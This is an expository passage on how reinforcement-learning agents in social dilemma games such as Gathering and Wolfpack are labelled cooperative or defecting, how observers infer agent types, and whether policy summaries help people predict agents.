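The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and players have at least one of two reasons to defect. These are greed (T > R), where exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it, and fear (P > S), where defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than being exploited. A prisoner's dilemma has both. In Gathering, an aggressive player can take all the apples while a peaceful rival is off the map. Two aggressive players keep removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, unlike a peaceful player facing an aggressive one.

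Most of the social dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced both prisoner's dilemmas and games with only greed or only fear.

For this step, however, they chose the cooperative and defecting Gathering policies by training environment rather than by measured behaviour. The cooperative policies came from environments with plentiful apples and little to gain from conflict, and the defecting ones from environments where apples were scarce and a hit removed a player for a long time. Policies from the harsher environments did generally fire more, but a peaceful policy trained there would still have counted as defecting.

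*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses the same general approach. It defines these games by two separate sets of policies, finds the policies with learning algorithms, and then treats each policy as a single choice.

When a whole policy is treated as one choice, a "cooperative" policy corresponds to the action C rather than to a strategy such as tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player in Gathering would collect apples peacefully until it was attacked, then start shooting. Leibo and colleagues' agents could not do this reliably, because they chose each action from the current image alone and could not remember an attack that had left the screen.

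### Two policies with the same label

Wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. Some found each other first and hunted together. In other cases, a wolf found the prey first and waited beside it until its partner arrived. Both kinds of wolf capture in pairs, so both can score 0 and receive the label "cooperative".

Two wolves with the same label could behave very differently with a new partner, so someone who knew only the label could not tell what to expect. If the partner stayed in a far corner, a wolf that looks for its partner first would go there, while one that waits beside the prey might wait for the rest of the episode.

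In Gathering, the measure counts shots regardless of their purpose. Suppose one player fires whenever it sees a rival near an apple, and another fires only when the rival's beam is on the screen. Both might fire in 5% of steps against an aggressive rival, but the second would never fire against a peaceful one. A researcher could therefore tell them apart by changing the opponent, much as a planned defection separates tit-for-tat from Always Cooperate.

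The labels also leave out how hard each kind of behaviour is to learn. When Leibo and colleagues gave agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Defecting in Gathering means aiming at a moving rival, which is harder than picking apples, while cooperating in Wolfpack means hunting together, which is harder than hunting alone. The same change to the agents can therefore have opposite effects in two games with the same kind of payoff table.

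In both games, more patient agents, which gave more weight to future rewards, defected more. This is surprising because patience can support cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, however, the benefit of defecting comes later, when the shooter collects apples undisturbed.

Newer collections of games still need a separate measure for each game. *SocialJax* (2025) counts cleaned river tiles in a game about pollution, coins of the player's own colour in another, and apples left on the map in a game about overharvesting. An agent that never moved would leave every apple in place, so the apple count alone could not distinguish inaction from learned restraint.

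### Predicting an agent from a list of types

In another approach, an agent that meets a stranger starts with several complete programs, called types, and works out which one the stranger is most likely running. This avoids having to decide which behaviour counts as cooperative. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a type as a black box that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each possible action. An expert can write the types by hand, or a computer can generate them from past data. Researchers have used the method in grid worlds where agents chase prey or collect food.

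The observer gives each type a prior probability and updates it after every move, with the same arithmetic that SFEM uses to assign a player to a strategy. It multiplies the prior by the probability of each observed action under that type, then rescales the results to add up to one. Here, though, the observer is also a player and uses the result to plan its next move. Since each type is a complete program, the observer can plan for situations that have not yet come up.

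Suppose that a wolf in Wolfpack is trying to predict its partner and considers two types equally likely. A partner-first wolf moves towards the other wolf 80% of the time, and a prey-first wolf moves towards the prey 80% of the time. Each splits its remaining moves equally between the other two directions in the table, which shows 30 moves:

| | Partner-first type predicts | Prey-first type predicts | Observed |
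|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the other wolf | 24 | 3 | 12 |
| Towards the prey | 3 | 24 | 9 |
| Elsewhere | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Each move towards the other wolf multiplies the odds in favour of partner-first by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and each move towards the prey divides them by 8. Other moves don't change the odds. The final odds are 8^(12 − 9), or 512 to 1, so the observer is 99.8% sure that its partner is a partner-first wolf.

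Yet a partner-first wolf would make 12 or fewer of its 30 moves towards the other wolf in only about two of every million such records. Random wandering would explain the moves much better, but it is not on the list of types. As with the language-model classifiers, the probabilities must add up to one, so the wrong type that fits less badly gets nearly all of the probability.

More observations do not solve this problem. Albrecht and colleagues build on a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which guarantees that a player's predictions of future play become accurate. The theorem essentially requires the player to have given some probability to everything that can really happen, and a short list of guesses may not do that. An observer can still complete some tasks with a wrong type, and Albrecht and colleagues work out conditions under which it will.

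People may also switch between simple types during a game, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy allowed for this in earlier experiments with human players. *RecBayes* (2025) extended Bayesian identification to large worlds where the observer never sees its teammates' actions directly.

### A test that can reject every type

To find out whether a type is wrong, the observer has to compare it with the agent's moves and not just with other types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, built a statistical test that does this while the game is going on:

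1. At every step, record the agent's action and the probabilities that the type gave to each possible action.
2. Calculate a score for how well the actions fit. One such score divides the probability of the chosen action by that of the likeliest action, then averages over all steps.
3. Have the type generate many artificial sequences of actions from the same histories, and score those too.
4. Fit a bell-shaped curve, which may be lopsided, to the differences in score that arise among the artificial sequences.
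5. Reject the type if the curve's height at the real agent's value is less than 1% of its peak.

For the wolf above, the score in step 2 is 1 for each move towards the other wolf and 0.125 for any other move. A partner-first wolf would average 0.825, and over 30 moves its score would typically vary by about 0.06. The observed wolf scores 0.475 as a partner-first wolf and 0.39 as a prey-first wolf. The observer can reject both types, but cannot tell from the test what the wolf is doing instead.

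Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the method on agents whose action probabilities changed randomly from step to step, regardless of what anyone else did. They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. With suitable scores, the test decided correctly at nearly 100% of steps, even with 20 possible actions. It failed to reject wrong hypotheses when the only score compared overall action frequencies, because any two of these agents use each action about equally often in the long run.

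Results were mixed for agents that adapt to their opponents. In 78 games with two actions per player, the test seldom rejected a correct hypothesis but often failed to reject a wrong one. If an agent's program is a decision tree and play never reaches some of its branches, the test does not reject a hypothesis that is wrong only about those branches. Accuracy improved considerably when the other player moved at random, because play then reached more of the tree. Accuracy remained fairly low for neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost the same action probabilities.

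Such a test would help with the Q-learning programs whose fit to their labels worsened as their memory grew, because it evaluates each program separately instead of giving an average σ. When both the program and the proposed strategy are deterministic, the test is unnecessary, since a single move that differs from the strategy rules it out. On a large map, the unseen branches are a bigger obstacle, because random movement may never produce the encounters that matter.

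### Do descriptions help people choose or predict?

Even a correct description is useful only if it helps people do something better. Amir and Amir (2018) tested this in *HIGHLIGHTS* with short videos of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. Their program selects the moments when the choice of action matters most, measured by the difference between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values, and shows what happened just before and after.

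The researchers used three agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. In the first experiment, 40 people watched videos of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents if they picked the better one. Each person saw three kinds of video: highlights, randomly chosen clips, and clips from the start of play.

Highlights multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 12.09 compared with clips from the start, and by 2.38 compared with random clips. If people were right half the time with random clips, the second improvement would raise that to 70%. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. For that pair, people chose better with highlights than with random clips but were no more confident.

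A second experiment with 48 people tested a version of the highlights that avoids showing similar moments. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, this version improved people's odds of picking the better player by a factor of 4.2 over ordinary highlights. It made no significant difference for the other pairs. Both kinds of highlights worked better than random clips. But people can pick the better player without knowing its strategy, and Amir and Amir left the question of how well people can predict an agent's actions to future work.

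*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared video highlights with written summaries. A program turned an agent's observations and actions into text, and GPT-4 Turbo summarized the text. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One took an efficient route, one could see only nearby squares, and one moved at random. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summary to the video.

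The participants then received one of the two kinds of summary and had to pick the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than chance, but they did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, where 1 would mean no difference, with p-values between 0.31 and 0.41.

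The summary of the short-sighted agent is the closest to a named strategy. It describes a "right-wall method", in which the agent goes forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns. Readers of the text were significantly more confident than viewers of the video only for this agent, but they were not significantly more accurate. A recognizable rule may make people think they understand an agent better than they do.

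An explanation can also improve people's performance without their strongly preferring it. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how several agents coordinated, but they showed only a limited preference for it over the baseline.

How much people learn about an agent depends on the kind of explanation. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) had 100 people identify an agent's goal, a task where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy was 53.0% and 34.9% with two methods that explain future outcomes, and 28.7% and 22.5% with two that focus mainly on the next action. Explanations of a single move evidently gave people little idea of the agent's goal.

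In a pilot for *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), 30 participants read sequences of actions by video-game characters and chose which of two personality descriptions had produced each one. They were right in 612 of 900 judgments (68%), where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied widely between sequences. At least 80% of participants chose correctly for 15 of the 30 sequences, but fewer than 40% did for five others.

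Descriptions can also fail to help people who play alongside an agent. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play a cooperative cooking game with a trained partner. For some, the partner used text or speech to announce its current task, such as putting an onion in a pot. Teams averaged 114.17 points with announcements and 125.00 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). The experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect in either direction. The partner also sometimes changed tasks after announcing one, so its announcements were not always reliable.

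No controlled study appears to have tested whether people who know the name of an agent's strategy predict its moves better than people who have only watched it play. Existing designs could be adapted to test this. Participants in *CausalXRL* (2026) choose a strategy-game agent's next plan from eight options, and those in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) predict a robot's actions in environments they have not seen. An experimenter could show two groups the same game with no defections, tell one group that the agent plays tit-for-tat, and ask both what the agent will do after a defection. Adding a third group that is told the wrong strategy name would show how far people trust a familiar name over the moves they have watched.
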